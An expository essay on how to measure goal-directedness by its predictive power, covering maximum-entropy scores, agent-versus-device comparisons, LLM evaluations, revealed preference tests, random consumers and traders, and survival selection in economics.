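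The score is zero if the system cannot affect the target, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the most random of them is the uniform guess. For example, a mouse scores zero for any utility function over tomorrow's weather.

The score also cannot exceed the sum over all decisions of the logarithm of the number of available actions. This limit is log 2 = 0.69 nats per decision with two actions and log 10 = 2.30 nats with ten. Ten perfectly predicted choices can therefore favour the model over guessing by a factor of 1,024 if each is between two actions, or ten billion if each is among ten.

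A system reaches the limit if its policy is the only optimal one or the only worst one. Suppose a box has ten buttons, nine of which release food, and a rat always presses the same one of the nine. The food model can predict only that the rat will avoid the tenth button, so it gives each of the others a probability of 1/9. The model's gain over a uniform guess is log(10/9), or about 0.11 nats, even though the rat always gets food.

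These figures assume that the modeller knows the mouse's policy. A modeller who has only a record of the mouse's choices can average over that record instead. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as an unbiased estimate, but it is unbiased only if beta is chosen beforehand. Fitting beta to the same record inflates the score. A mouse that chooses at random has a true score of zero, yet after ten recorded choices the best-fitting beta will on average appear to gain about 0.05 nats per choice, because the mouse will usually have gone towards the cheese more often than away from it, or the reverse. A modeller who also searches through many utility functions will usually find a larger false gain. Fitting both beta and the utility function on one set of choices and scoring them on another avoids this inflation.

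### Easy goals and careless walkers

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system one square further up than its chosen move would take it. Each step in the goal region earns 10 points, each step on a cliff square loses 10, and each step elsewhere loses 1.

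Each policy received two scores. The first used the true reward as the utility function. The second came from a search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy. The search used a small neural network to represent the candidate functions and adjusted it together with beta.

One experiment made the goal easier to reach by extending it to 2, 3 or 4 squares along the top row and down the last column, and scored an optimal policy for each version. The table gives the totals, in nats.

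| Length of goal region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Best-fitting function found | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

As the goal region grows, more policies do well. The most random policy that earns the same reward spreads its moves over more of the routes to the goal, so it gives less probability to the optimal policy's moves, as in the example of the rat with nine good buttons. But the optimal policy consistently heads for the nearest goal squares. A narrower utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better, so the second score stays high.

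The reward a system was optimised for may predict its behaviour less well than a narrower function does, at least on the grid where the system was observed. If a wall cut off the nearest squares, the narrower function might not predict that the system would head for the others.

In the first column, the best-fitting function scores 34.3 and the true reward 37.8, although a search over utility functions should do at least as well as the true one. The search probably stopped short of the best function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it guarantees only a lower bound, because it can settle on a function that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

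In the other experiment, the walker took an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acted at random. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score fell from 2.4 to 0.008 nats for the true reward and from 26.1 to 0.09 nats for the best-fitting function. A measure of predictive gain should fall like this, because the more randomly the walker acts, the less it looks as though it is pursuing anything.

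The 2.4 is more surprising. A policy with no random moves scored 37.8 on the original goal, so a 10% error rate removed nearly the whole score. This is probably because a high beta implies that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, whereas the careless walker is as likely to step off a cliff as to make a harmless detour. The model needs a low beta to account for the falls, but then it predicts all the ordinary steps badly. The best-fitting function can avoid some of this by assigning the cliff too small a penalty. A low score can therefore mean that the system has a different goal, or that it has the right goal but makes mistakes in a pattern that doesn't fit the model.

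### Agents and devices

A uniform guess is also a weak baseline. The rule "this mouse always goes right" attributes no goal to the mouse and can easily beat guessing, so we want to know whether a utility function predicts better than the best description that doesn't use goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg had already made a similar comparison in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They asked how likely a system is, given its behaviour, to be an "agent", described by the function it optimises, rather than a "device", described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs.

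Their system was a triangle moving up, down, left or right in a walled grid that contained a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. Each agent hypothesis says that the triangle wants to reach one particular balloon and takes an optimal step towards it with probability 1 − ε. The four balloons have equal prior probability, as do all values of ε. Each device hypothesis links the triangle's next move to its last move and to whatever is in the square directly ahead. There are 24 such contexts and four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules that never choose at random. Devices may make random errors as well. Agents as a group and devices as a group each start with a probability of 1/2, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

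P(agent given path) = P(path given agent) / [P(path given agent) + P(path given device)].

The experimenters steered the triangle along six paths themselves. The table shows the loss, in nats, for each group of hypotheses on each path. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the group assigned to the triangle's moves, so lower is better.

| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
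| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A single short rule predicts every turn the wall-turner makes, so adding a goal of avoiding walls doesn't improve the prediction. On the slow route to the blue balloon, the triangle takes almost twice as many steps as it needs, but the goal of reaching the balloon still predicts its behaviour better than any simple reaction does.

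The random path shows why comparing two hypotheses only with each other can mislead. The device hypotheses beat the agent hypotheses by 2.47 nats, which gives the device description a probability of 0.92. But both groups did worse than a uniform guess among four directions, which would have lost 100 × log 4 = 138.63 nats. On the slow route to the blue balloon, the uniform guess would have lost 91.5 nats over 66 steps. The agent hypotheses did about 19 nats better than that and the device hypotheses about 8 nats better, so the goal does help prediction there.

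The prior matters more in some cases than in others. When the triangle runs in circles, the evidence favours devices by nearly 300 million to one, and few observers would start with priors strong enough to overturn that. The straight run to the magenta balloon favours agents by only about 940 to one, so an observer who initially thought agents a thousand times less likely would be roughly undecided.

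The result for the fifth path depends on an extra assumption by Orseau and colleagues, that the agent can change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without it, the agent hypotheses' loss rises from 30.30 to 92.14 nats, and the device hypotheses predict the path better. A goal that may change at every step could fit almost any path, but each change lowers the hypothesis's probability, so the explanation works only if changes are rare.

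The choice of possible devices probably matters most. The ones used here can't detect a balloon until they face it. A device that sensed the direction of the magenta balloon and stepped that way would predict the straight run about as well as the goal does. Likewise, a thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the other extreme. It reacts to the position without looking ahead, so in one sense it is a pure device. But describing it as one means listing an enormous number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words and predicts a good deal.

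If every computable device were included, with shorter descriptions favoured in the usual way, the devices would include programs that plan towards goals. A description in terms of goals could then be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of a planner. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for computing time. Agents would receive no such penalty for their planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on the length of goals, but they give no independent argument for its size. Their experiments avoid the problem by fixing two small classes in advance, which is less elegant but makes it easier to see what each result depends on.

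### Which variables to look at

MacDermott and colleagues point out that maximum entropy goal-directedness depends heavily on which target variables the modeller chooses. If the target includes the system's own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class includes the rule-following utility function discussed earlier. They therefore think we would learn little from scoring a language model against the text it produces.

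They reply that the modeller can leave the actions out of the target and use, for example, the squares that the system visits. This helps, but outcomes can still reveal which actions were taken. Suppose the target contains the side where the cheese started and the side where the mouse ended up. For any deterministic mouse, even one that goes right only when the cheese is on the left, some utility function over this pair gives a perfect score of 0.69. The modeller can't just leave out the starting conditions, because a robot that fetches whatever its owner names will look erratic unless the target includes the owner's request. The modeller therefore has to decide which combinations of circumstance and outcome the system could plausibly care about, which is the same restriction on utility functions that prediction already needed.

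Leaving out the right variable lowers the score. A mouse that ignores the cheese because it is looking for shade will score close to zero for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest reading the score as the evidence of goals that a particular set of variables provides, and they warn that a system with a low score may still have goals.

Even a high score may not identify the final goal. Suppose a rat can affect whether it gets food only through a lever. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the rat's score for the best utility function over lever positions is at least as high as its score for the best one over food. This helps someone who wants to predict next week's behaviour from today's, since a system steering towards something next week must also be steering towards something tomorrow. But the modeller can't tell from the score whether the rat would still press the lever if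 it stopped producing food.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a "reference frame". This frame includes the boundary between the system and its environment, which causal variables to consider, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a stick in someone's hand might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but suggest that predictive power might provide a principle for making them. Someone interested only in prediction can accept most of the argument, because once the modeller has chosen the variables, the system's new behaviour determines whether the forecasts are correct.

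Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid choosing a particular utility function. They draw many reward functions at random, find a near-optimal policy for each, and train a classifier to distinguish these policies from policies drawn at random. A policy's score is the odds the classifier gives that it came from the optimised group, so a probability of 90% gives a score of 0.9/0.1 = 9. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always stay where it was. The most informative single feature was how often a policy stayed. Policies that kept moving, and reached states with more onward routes, looked more goal-directed. A system whose only goal was to remain in one state would presumably get a low score. The method therefore replaces the choice of target variables with a choice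 of which reward functions to draw and how often.

### Stones, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the most sustained criticism in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They begin with variations on the mouse example. If the grid contains no cheese, no strategy is better than any other, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese. If the mouse is replaced by a stone, the stone can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole, the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. They say that the behavioural definition, unless it is qualified, makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence.

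These examples are weak criticisms of a measure of prediction. In the grid without cheese, the mouse can't affect the target, so the score is zero. The stone has only one action, and the logarithm of one is zero, so it can't score above zero for anything. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the result about systems that can't affect their target may already deal with the stone. They object that a score of zero for every behaviour makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but zero is the right score for a forecaster, because knowing the utility function would not improve on a guess.

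They think this reply might not apply to the black hole, depending on how the example is formalised. If the target is whether the mouse falls in, every policy attains the same expected utility and the score is again zero. If the target also includes the side from which it falls in, the score can be positive, because a mouse might care about that. So here too, the score depends on the chosen variables.

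It is harder to decide how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. If these goals all lead to the same moves in the grid where the mouse was observed, they predict those moves equally well and the score can't separate them. The difference matters if someone replaces the cheese with ham, because only some of these goals would still lead the mouse to the food.

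The standard calculation breaks down when two competing mice can each smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. Each mouse's best move then depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop. Even if one mouse moves first, the other has to work out whether a rival walking away from the cheese is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The modeller can treat the second mouse as part of the environment as long as its habits are stable, but not once it begins to adapt to the first, as traders in a market constantly adapt to each other.

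Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They infer that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that the goal can't be recognised from the weights, though they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result. The experiment also doesn't bear directly on Xu and Rivera's work with 10,000 decision problems, because their classifier used features of the policies, such as how often they stayed put, rather than raw weights.

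Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any score describes the fit between a system and a model of it. They propose watching how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations instead, but are open to using the existing measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues give similar advice, recommending that the score be treated as evidence relative to a set of variables. For forecasting, the fit between model and system is what matters anyway.

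### Telling goals from abilities

The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time might have little interest in cheese, or it might want the cheese badly but mistake where it is on one trial in five. Both mice score 0.19 nats, with a beta of log 2. Making the cheese easier to see should improve the second mouse's success rate a lot, but might not improve the first's.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this complaint about earlier measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness and the agent-device comparison. Their alternative asks how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

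goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choice) / (best result possible with its abilities − result of random choice).

In one task, a system has to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest tower it can, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings of each block's height. The researchers first ask the system only to estimate a block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured with the same accuracy and stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. Suppose two random blocks would reach 15 cm on average, the simulated tower 18 cm, and the system's actual tower 17 cm. The system scores 2/3, because its tower is 2 cm taller than the random average and the simulated tower is 3 cm taller. Most of the language models they tested fell short of a full score on at least some tasks.

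This turns the utility-maximiser model into a forecast that can turn out wrong. The researchers measure the system's abilities on one task and use them to predict its result on another, assuming that it does its best. The forecast covers only the height of the tower, not the steps the system will take to build it. It also requires a list of the relevant abilities, and a score above 1 would show that the researchers had misjudged them.

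Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, address the same ambiguity by trying to read the system's beliefs. They had a language model navigate grids towards a goal square and compared its moves with optimal ones. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to recover where the model represented itself and the goal. A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's internal map of it. They found the model's actions broadly consistent with the maps they recovered.

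The same method would distinguish the two mice if someone could build a reliable probe for a mouse. One mouse wants the cheese but misjudges where it is. A utility function applied to that mouse's beliefs would predict every move, including the wrong ones, and improve prediction by the full 0.69 nats per choice. With beta alone, an observer can predict how often the mouse will make a wrong move, but not when.

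## How a restricted action set makes prediction easier and evidence weaker

A tram on a single track can go forwards, go backwards or stop. Someone who assumes the driver wants to reach the terminus can predict the tram's route exactly. But a driver with no interest in the terminus would follow the same route, because there is only one track.

Restricting a system's actions leaves less to predict, so a utility-maximiser model makes fewer mistakes. But systems that maximise nothing can then also behave as the model predicts, so its success is weaker evidence that a system is maximising utility. For single choices, the limit on how much the model can improve prediction already reflects this. The two effects are harder to see when a restriction leaves many actions open, as a shopper's budget does.

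### Consistency on a budget

Suppose a shopper spends a fixed income on two goods. The baskets that cost exactly that income form a *budget line*, which is the shopper's action set. An economist sees the prices and the shopper's chosen basket on several occasions.

If a shopper buys basket A when basket B costs no more, economists say the shopper has revealed a preference for A over B. The preference is strict if B costs less, because the shopper could have bought B and had money left over. Revealed preferences can form chains, such as A over B and B over C. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from one basket to another, the shopper never reveals a strict preference for the second over the first.

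In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies for data of this kind. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give the theorem as three equivalent statements:

1. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits every choice. (Concave means, roughly, that extra goods add less and less utility.)
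2. There are numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ, one pair for each occasion and with every λᵢ positive, such that for all occasions i and j, Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of basket i at occasion j's prices − cost of basket j at those prices).
3. The choices satisfy GARP.

In the second statement, Uᵢ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion i, and λⱼ is what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper on occasion j. A computer can check whether such numbers exist, because the inequalities are linear and finite in number. The word "increasing" in the first statement excludes the constant function.

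Take a shopper with $10 to spend each day. On Monday a bag of rice costs $1 and a bag of beans $2, and on Tuesday rice costs $2 and beans $1. Suppose the shopper buys 2 bags of rice and 4 of beans on Monday, then 4 of rice and 2 of beans on Tuesday. Each basket cost $10 on the day and would have cost $8 on the other day, so the shopper has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other. Afriat's inequalities become

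U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − 2λ(Tuesday) and U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − 2λ(Monday).

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2 × (λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ bags of each good. To violate GARP, the shopper must buy fewer than 3⅓ bags of rice on Monday, when rice is cheap, and fewer than 3⅓ bags of beans on Tuesday, when beans are cheap. Each of these ranges covers a third of its budget line. A shopper who picks a point uniformly at random on each line therefore violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and passes with probability 8/9.

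The model also gives weak forecasts here. If Monday's basket contains 8 bags of rice and 1 of beans, the shopper could not have afforded it on Tuesday, so any basket on Tuesday's line is consistent with the model. Monday's choice restricts Tuesday's only if the shopper could also have afforded it on Tuesday, which is true of a third of the baskets on Monday's line. Even then, it rules out just a third of Tuesday's possible baskets. To predict more, the economist needs a narrower class of utility functions.

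If the budget lines don't cross, the model doesn't rule out any choices. Suppose the shopper's income doubles between Monday and Tuesday while prices stay the same. The shopper can afford every Monday basket on Tuesday but no Tuesday basket on Monday, so the choices can't form a cycle. *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (Peck, 2004) points out that two random choices from such lines always fit some stable utility function. A household whose income grew quickly between two surveys may therefore look perfectly rational however it spent the money.

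### How often random choice passes

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned this calculation into a general method. The economist keeps the prices and incomes from the real data and generates many sets of random choices on those budget lines. The power of the test is the fraction of these sets that violate the consistency condition. In the rice and beans example it is 1/9, or 0.11.

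One can then ask whether real shoppers do better than random ones. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, do this with a measure due to the economist Reinhard Selten:

score = share of real shoppers who pass − share of random choosers who pass.

If 95% of real shoppers passed the rice and beans test, the score would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. On a harder test that only 60% of real shoppers and 5% of random choosers passed, it would be 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Many more real shoppers fail the harder test, but it gives much better evidence that utility maximisation accurately describes something about the people who took it. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a panel survey of Spanish households and found that it can radically change the assessment of how well the theory performs.

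Economists often forgive small violations, which makes a test even easier to pass. The usual measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, which is 1 if the choices satisfy GARP. Otherwise, one minus the index is the smallest fraction of each budget that the shopper must be allowed to waste for the choices to count as approximately consistent. The shopper in the example scores 0.8, because each day's basket would have cost $8 of the $10 budget at the other day's prices. If an economist accepts any score of at least 0.9, the random chooser's pass rate on those two budgets rises from 89% to 93%.

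Using more decisions usually makes a test much harder to pass by chance. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) studies whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time. Random choices would pass one of its tests, which compares two decisions, 43% of the time, but would pass the strictest of its full tests about once in ten million attempts.

Crawford and Tian proved that, for a fixed number of observations, the random chooser's pass rate on the consistency test approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying and don't become too extreme. In their illustration, the random chooser passes 82% of the time with two goods and about 95% with three.

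When there are many goods, random choosers almost always pass, because a violation requires at least one basket that leans heavily towards goods that were cheaper on another occasion. Someone who divides a budget at random among many goods almost always spreads it too evenly for that, much as a long series of coin tosses almost always comes out near half heads. In simulations with price variation taken from the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households, random choosers passed 99.96% of the time with 24 goods and ten observations. With 20 goods, they passed at least 95% of the time even with 50 observations.

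A test is stronger when the model excludes a larger fraction of the available behaviour. The number of options is a poor guide to this, because the model may allow an enormous number of them, as it does for a shopper with 24 goods.

Narrowing the class of utility functions restores much of the test's power. If the 24 goods fall into six groups of four, and total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each group, the random chooser's pass rate falls from 99.96% to 0.5%. But a shopper can now fail because the grouping is wrong. Someone whose taste for jam depends on how much bread is in the house will fail if bread and jam are in different groups, even though they maximise a sensible utility function.

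Bronars's method also assumes that a random chooser fairly represents people who don't maximise, but few real shoppers choose at random. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes a measure that avoids this assumption by calculating how much the budgets would have to change before a consistent record became inconsistent. Suppose the shopper bought 4 bags of rice and 3 of beans on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $11 on the other day, so an extra 10% of income would have produced a violation. If the shopper had instead bought 8 bags of rice and 1 of beans on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, it would have taken an extra 70%. The first record came closer to failing, so it gives somewhat better evidence of consistency.

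### Right on average

The economist Gary Becker had used random shoppers for a different purpose in 1962. He wanted to know whether the law of demand, that people buy less of a good as its price rises, depends on people being rational.

Suppose a shopper spends a random share of income on one good and the rest on another, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average share is 1/2, so the average purchase is

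income / (2 × price).

A shopper who maximised √(x × y), where x and y are the quantities of the two goods, would buy exactly this. Economists call this an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, and its maximiser spends half of any income on each good. Peck (2006) shows in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* that the shares need not be uniformly distributed, as long as their distribution doesn't depend on prices or income. If the average share is 0.3, for instance, average demand is that of a Cobb-Douglas maximiser who puts a weight of 0.3 on the good.

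Peck also simulated random choosers with an income of $100 each.

| Price of the good | Purchase by the Cobb-Douglas maximiser | Average purchase by the random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 | 42.6 |
| $2 | 25 | 22.7 |
| $4 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

The individuals look different. One bought 42 units at $2 and only 23 at $1. Of the 14 choosers whose purchases Peck lists, 8 bought more at a higher price at least once. This is about what one should expect from random choosers, who have a one in four chance of buying less when the price halves.

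The size of the error depends on whether the economist is predicting one person's purchase or the average of many. At a price of $1, the maximiser model predicts 50 units. A single random chooser's purchase will differ from that by 25 units on average, while the average purchase of 10,000 such choosers will typically be within a quarter of a unit of it. A shop can therefore rely on the model to decide how much rice to order, but not to guess what the next customer will buy.

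Becker obtained a similar result for shoppers who stick to their habits. Suppose both goods cost $1, each shopper has an income of $10, and their usual baskets are spread evenly along the budget line. The price of the first good then rises to $2, and incomes rise to $15 so that a basket with five units of each is still just affordable. Shoppers who bought fewer than five units of the first good can keep buying their usual baskets. Those who bought more can't, and the most they can now buy is 7.5 units. If they settle at random between 5 and 7.5, their average purchase of the first good falls from 7.5 units to 6.25.

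Becker concluded that the main evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational supports treating them "as if" they were irrational equally well (quoted in Murray 2024, *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*). He took this as a defence of ordinary economics. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, use the same result to argue against assuming rationality. If we should judge assumptions by their predictions, as Friedman argued, and random choice predicts the same downward-sloping demand from weaker assumptions, then the prediction gives no reason to assume rationality. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), objects that showing an assumption to be unnecessary is a strange reason to keep it.

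They seem right about the sign of the effect, but economists usually want to know its size too. Peck's example of an estimate that matters for policy is that a 10% rise in cigarette prices might cut purchases by 6%. Becker's random smoker would cut them by 9%, because average purchases, income / (2 × price), fall by a factor of 1.1. The random model also implies that the price of tea doesn't affect how much coffee people buy. A maximiser model in which tea and coffee are substitutes can predict both effects better, although it needs data to set its parameters. So the budget explains why demand slopes down, but shoppers' tastes may still explain how steeply it does.

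The economist Israel Kirzner raised another objection soon after Becker's paper appeared. The shoppers in Becker's argument respond to prices but do nothing to set them, so the argument can't explain why a market arrives at one price rather than another. Kirzner thought that explaining this required people who learn when their plans fail.

### Traders with no intelligence

Thirty years later, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder seemed to show that prices don't depend on such people either. They simulated a *double auction*, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Experiments with human traders had already shown that prices in these auctions quickly settle near the level at which supply equals demand. Gode and Sunder replaced the humans with programs that named random prices.

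The unconstrained traders chose prices at random from a wide range, including prices at which they would lose money. The constrained traders also chose at random, but a buyer never bid more than the item was worth to her and a seller never asked for less than it cost him. Only the constrained traders captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

A small example shows how large the constraint's effect can be. Two buyers value a ticket at $100 and $60, and two owners value theirs at $40 and $80. The largest possible gain is $60, from a single trade between the $100 buyer and the $40 owner. Suppose a random buyer and a random owner meet, each names a price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If both can name any price from $0 to $100, everyone will trade sooner or later. The total gain is then (100 + 60) − (40 + 80) = $40, or 67% of the maximum.

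Now suppose each buyer bids at random between $0 and her value, and each owner asks at random between his value and $100. The best pair, the $100 buyer and the $40 owner, has a 30% chance of trading when they meet. The $100 buyer and the $80 owner have a 10% chance, the $60 buyer and the $40 owner about 5.6%, and the remaining pair can't trade. The best trade therefore comes first about 66% of the time, and the average gain rises to 89% of the maximum. A real double auction should do better, because the highest bid and the lowest ask stay open for everyone to see, and these usually come from the traders with the most to gain.

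Gode and Sunder credited the discipline of the market rather than the traders. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market has a rule against losing trades. An auction house can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more cash than she has, but it doesn't know what the item is worth to her and has no reason to care if she pays too much. The ban is therefore an assumption that traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off. Economists had proved in 1975 that random proposals accepted on those terms lead to an efficient outcome under fairly weak conditions. In the ticket example, this requires resale. If the $60 buyer ends up with a ticket, the owner who valued his at $80 can buy it from her.

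This objection changes what the result supports. We could expect efficient outcomes from any traders if the rules prevented losing trades, but if the traders' own caution prevents them, a forecast of efficiency will fail when they panic or misjudge what they are buying. Still, refusing to trade at a loss is a much weaker requirement than maximising profit, and we can't tell from high efficiency which of the two the traders are doing.

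Prices can distinguish constrained random traders from humans. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the random traders and 1.70 for humans. The random traders' prices drifted towards the expected level within a period, as the traders with the most to gain completed their trades and left, but scattered again when the next period began. The standard deviation was 1.74 in a model where traders estimate the chance that an offer will succeed and then make the offer with the highest expected gain. That model maximises expected utility, although its beliefs come from a simple rule of thumb.

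In some markets, even the average price can differ from the theoretical price. Suppose many sellers each have an item that cost them $50, and a smaller number of buyers each value it at $100. Competition between the sellers should push the price down to about $50. Random traders who avoid losses will trade anywhere between $50 and $100, so their average price will be well above $50. Every buyer still gets an item, so no gains from trade are lost. In 1997 the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten used simulated markets to show that random traders' average price is close to the theoretical price only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical.

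In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, Gode and Sunder (1997) traced a market's efficiency to its rules, so long as traders stay within them. They also examined the buyers and sellers who should not trade, such as the $60 buyer and the $80 owner in the ticket example. Without those two, random trading would always have captured the full gain in that example.

### Survivors

A restriction can also remove systems instead of actions. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian suggested that economists could predict what firms do without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit. Firms that make losses eventually disappear, so the survivors are those whose methods suit the conditions, whether managers found those methods by calculation, imitation or luck.

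Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be moving after a few hundred miles, and might wrongly credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, even if every traveller had chosen the same road as before.

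This shows that a utility-maximiser model can predict a population correctly even if none of its members respond to incentives. But before the petrol runs out, the travellers are on every road, and an observer who assumes they want to get far will be wrong about most of them.

The strictness of the filter varies too. Alchian's criterion for survival was positive profit, which may be much less than the maximum. Suppose bread sells for $3 a loaf, and three bakeries can make it for $2, $2.50 and $3.50. The third bakery closes, but the second survives with costs 25% higher than necessary. If the first can expand without its costs rising, the price will fall towards $2 and the second will close too. If the first has only one oven, the second may last indefinitely.

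*Irrationality proofness* (2013) gives a general version of this condition. Production in a competitive economy can be fully efficient despite some irrational firms, but only if the rational firms can together do everything the irrational ones can, and can expand in a suitable way. The result fails if too many firms are irrational. Competition doesn't remove irrational households in a comparable way. A family that wastes a tenth of its income on things it doesn't enjoy will be less happy, but it will remain in the market.

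The filter also needs time and lasting habits. If a bakery's costs were low this year only because of a lucky flour contract, its survival is weak evidence of what its costs will be next year. If conditions change faster than badly adapted firms close, the observer will always see many firms suited to conditions that no longer exist.

### Firms, parties and peasants

In 1994 the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn generalised from cases like these. They argued that rational-choice explanations work best where the environment tightly constrains people, and that much of the explanation then lies in the environment rather than in people's psychology. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they considered rational-choice theory "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

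Their main example is a firm in a competitive market. An economist can work out the firm's interests from its market position without interviewing the manager. Even if a new manager cared about prestige or the family name, we could expect much the same behaviour, because a firm that neglects profit for long won't survive. They also hold that political parties are more predictable than individual voters. A party that ignores votes loses power to one that doesn't, but a careless voter suffers almost no consequences because one vote hardly ever decides an election.

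If competition makes parties and firms predictable by restricting what they can do, the model should fit worse where competition is weaker. A party with a safe seat, or a firm with no rivals, has room to pursue aims other than votes or profit. The same firm may therefore become harder to predict after its last competitor closes, so it would be a mistake to class firms as predictable and people as unpredictable.

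Satz and Ferejohn's other example, from the political scientist James Scott, is peasants who live close to starvation and avoid risk. Suppose a family needs 8 sacks of grain a year. One kind of seed always yields 10 sacks, while another yields 20 in a good year and 5 in a bad one. If good and bad years are equally common, the second seed yields 12.5 sacks on average, but the family will probably plant the first.

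The family is still free to plant either seed, but scarcity makes the model's predictions more reliable by making one difference between the outcomes matter far more than any other. An observer needs to know very little about the family's tastes to guess that it wants to avoid starving. A random chooser would plant the risky seed half the time, so a correct prediction is evidence about the family as well as its situation.

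If families that plant the risky seed starve or leave in the first bad year, an observer who visits afterwards will find mostly safe seed in the fields, even if every family chose by tossing a coin. To tell whether families deliberately chose the safe seed, the observer would have to record what they plant before the bad year.

Some social scientists object to the whole approach. They argue that only individuals act, so an explanation should start with what individuals believe and want. Satz and Ferejohn accept that a structural explanation must be compatible with at least one account of what the individuals are doing, but they deny that it needs any particular one, since many different motives could produce the same behaviour in the same position. This reply is adequate for prediction as long as the position stays the same. To predict how managers would behave if a new law protected their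 firms from competition, a forecaster would need to know the managers' actual motives.

Inferring a system's general psychology from cases where its options are constrained is risky. An economist might find that competitive firms maximise profit and conclude that their owners would also treat their children as investments. That would be a mistake, because competition explains the firms' behaviour, not the owners' general psychology.

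### An ant on a beach

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described a similar mistake in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant crossing a beach on its way home turns to avoid a steep dune, goes round a pebble and doubles back from a hollow. Its path would look complicated on paper, but Simon argued that most of the complexity comes from the beach. The ant may need only a sense of where home is and a few rules for dealing with obstacles. Simon suggested that people, too, are fairly simple systems whose behaviour looks complex because their surroundings are.

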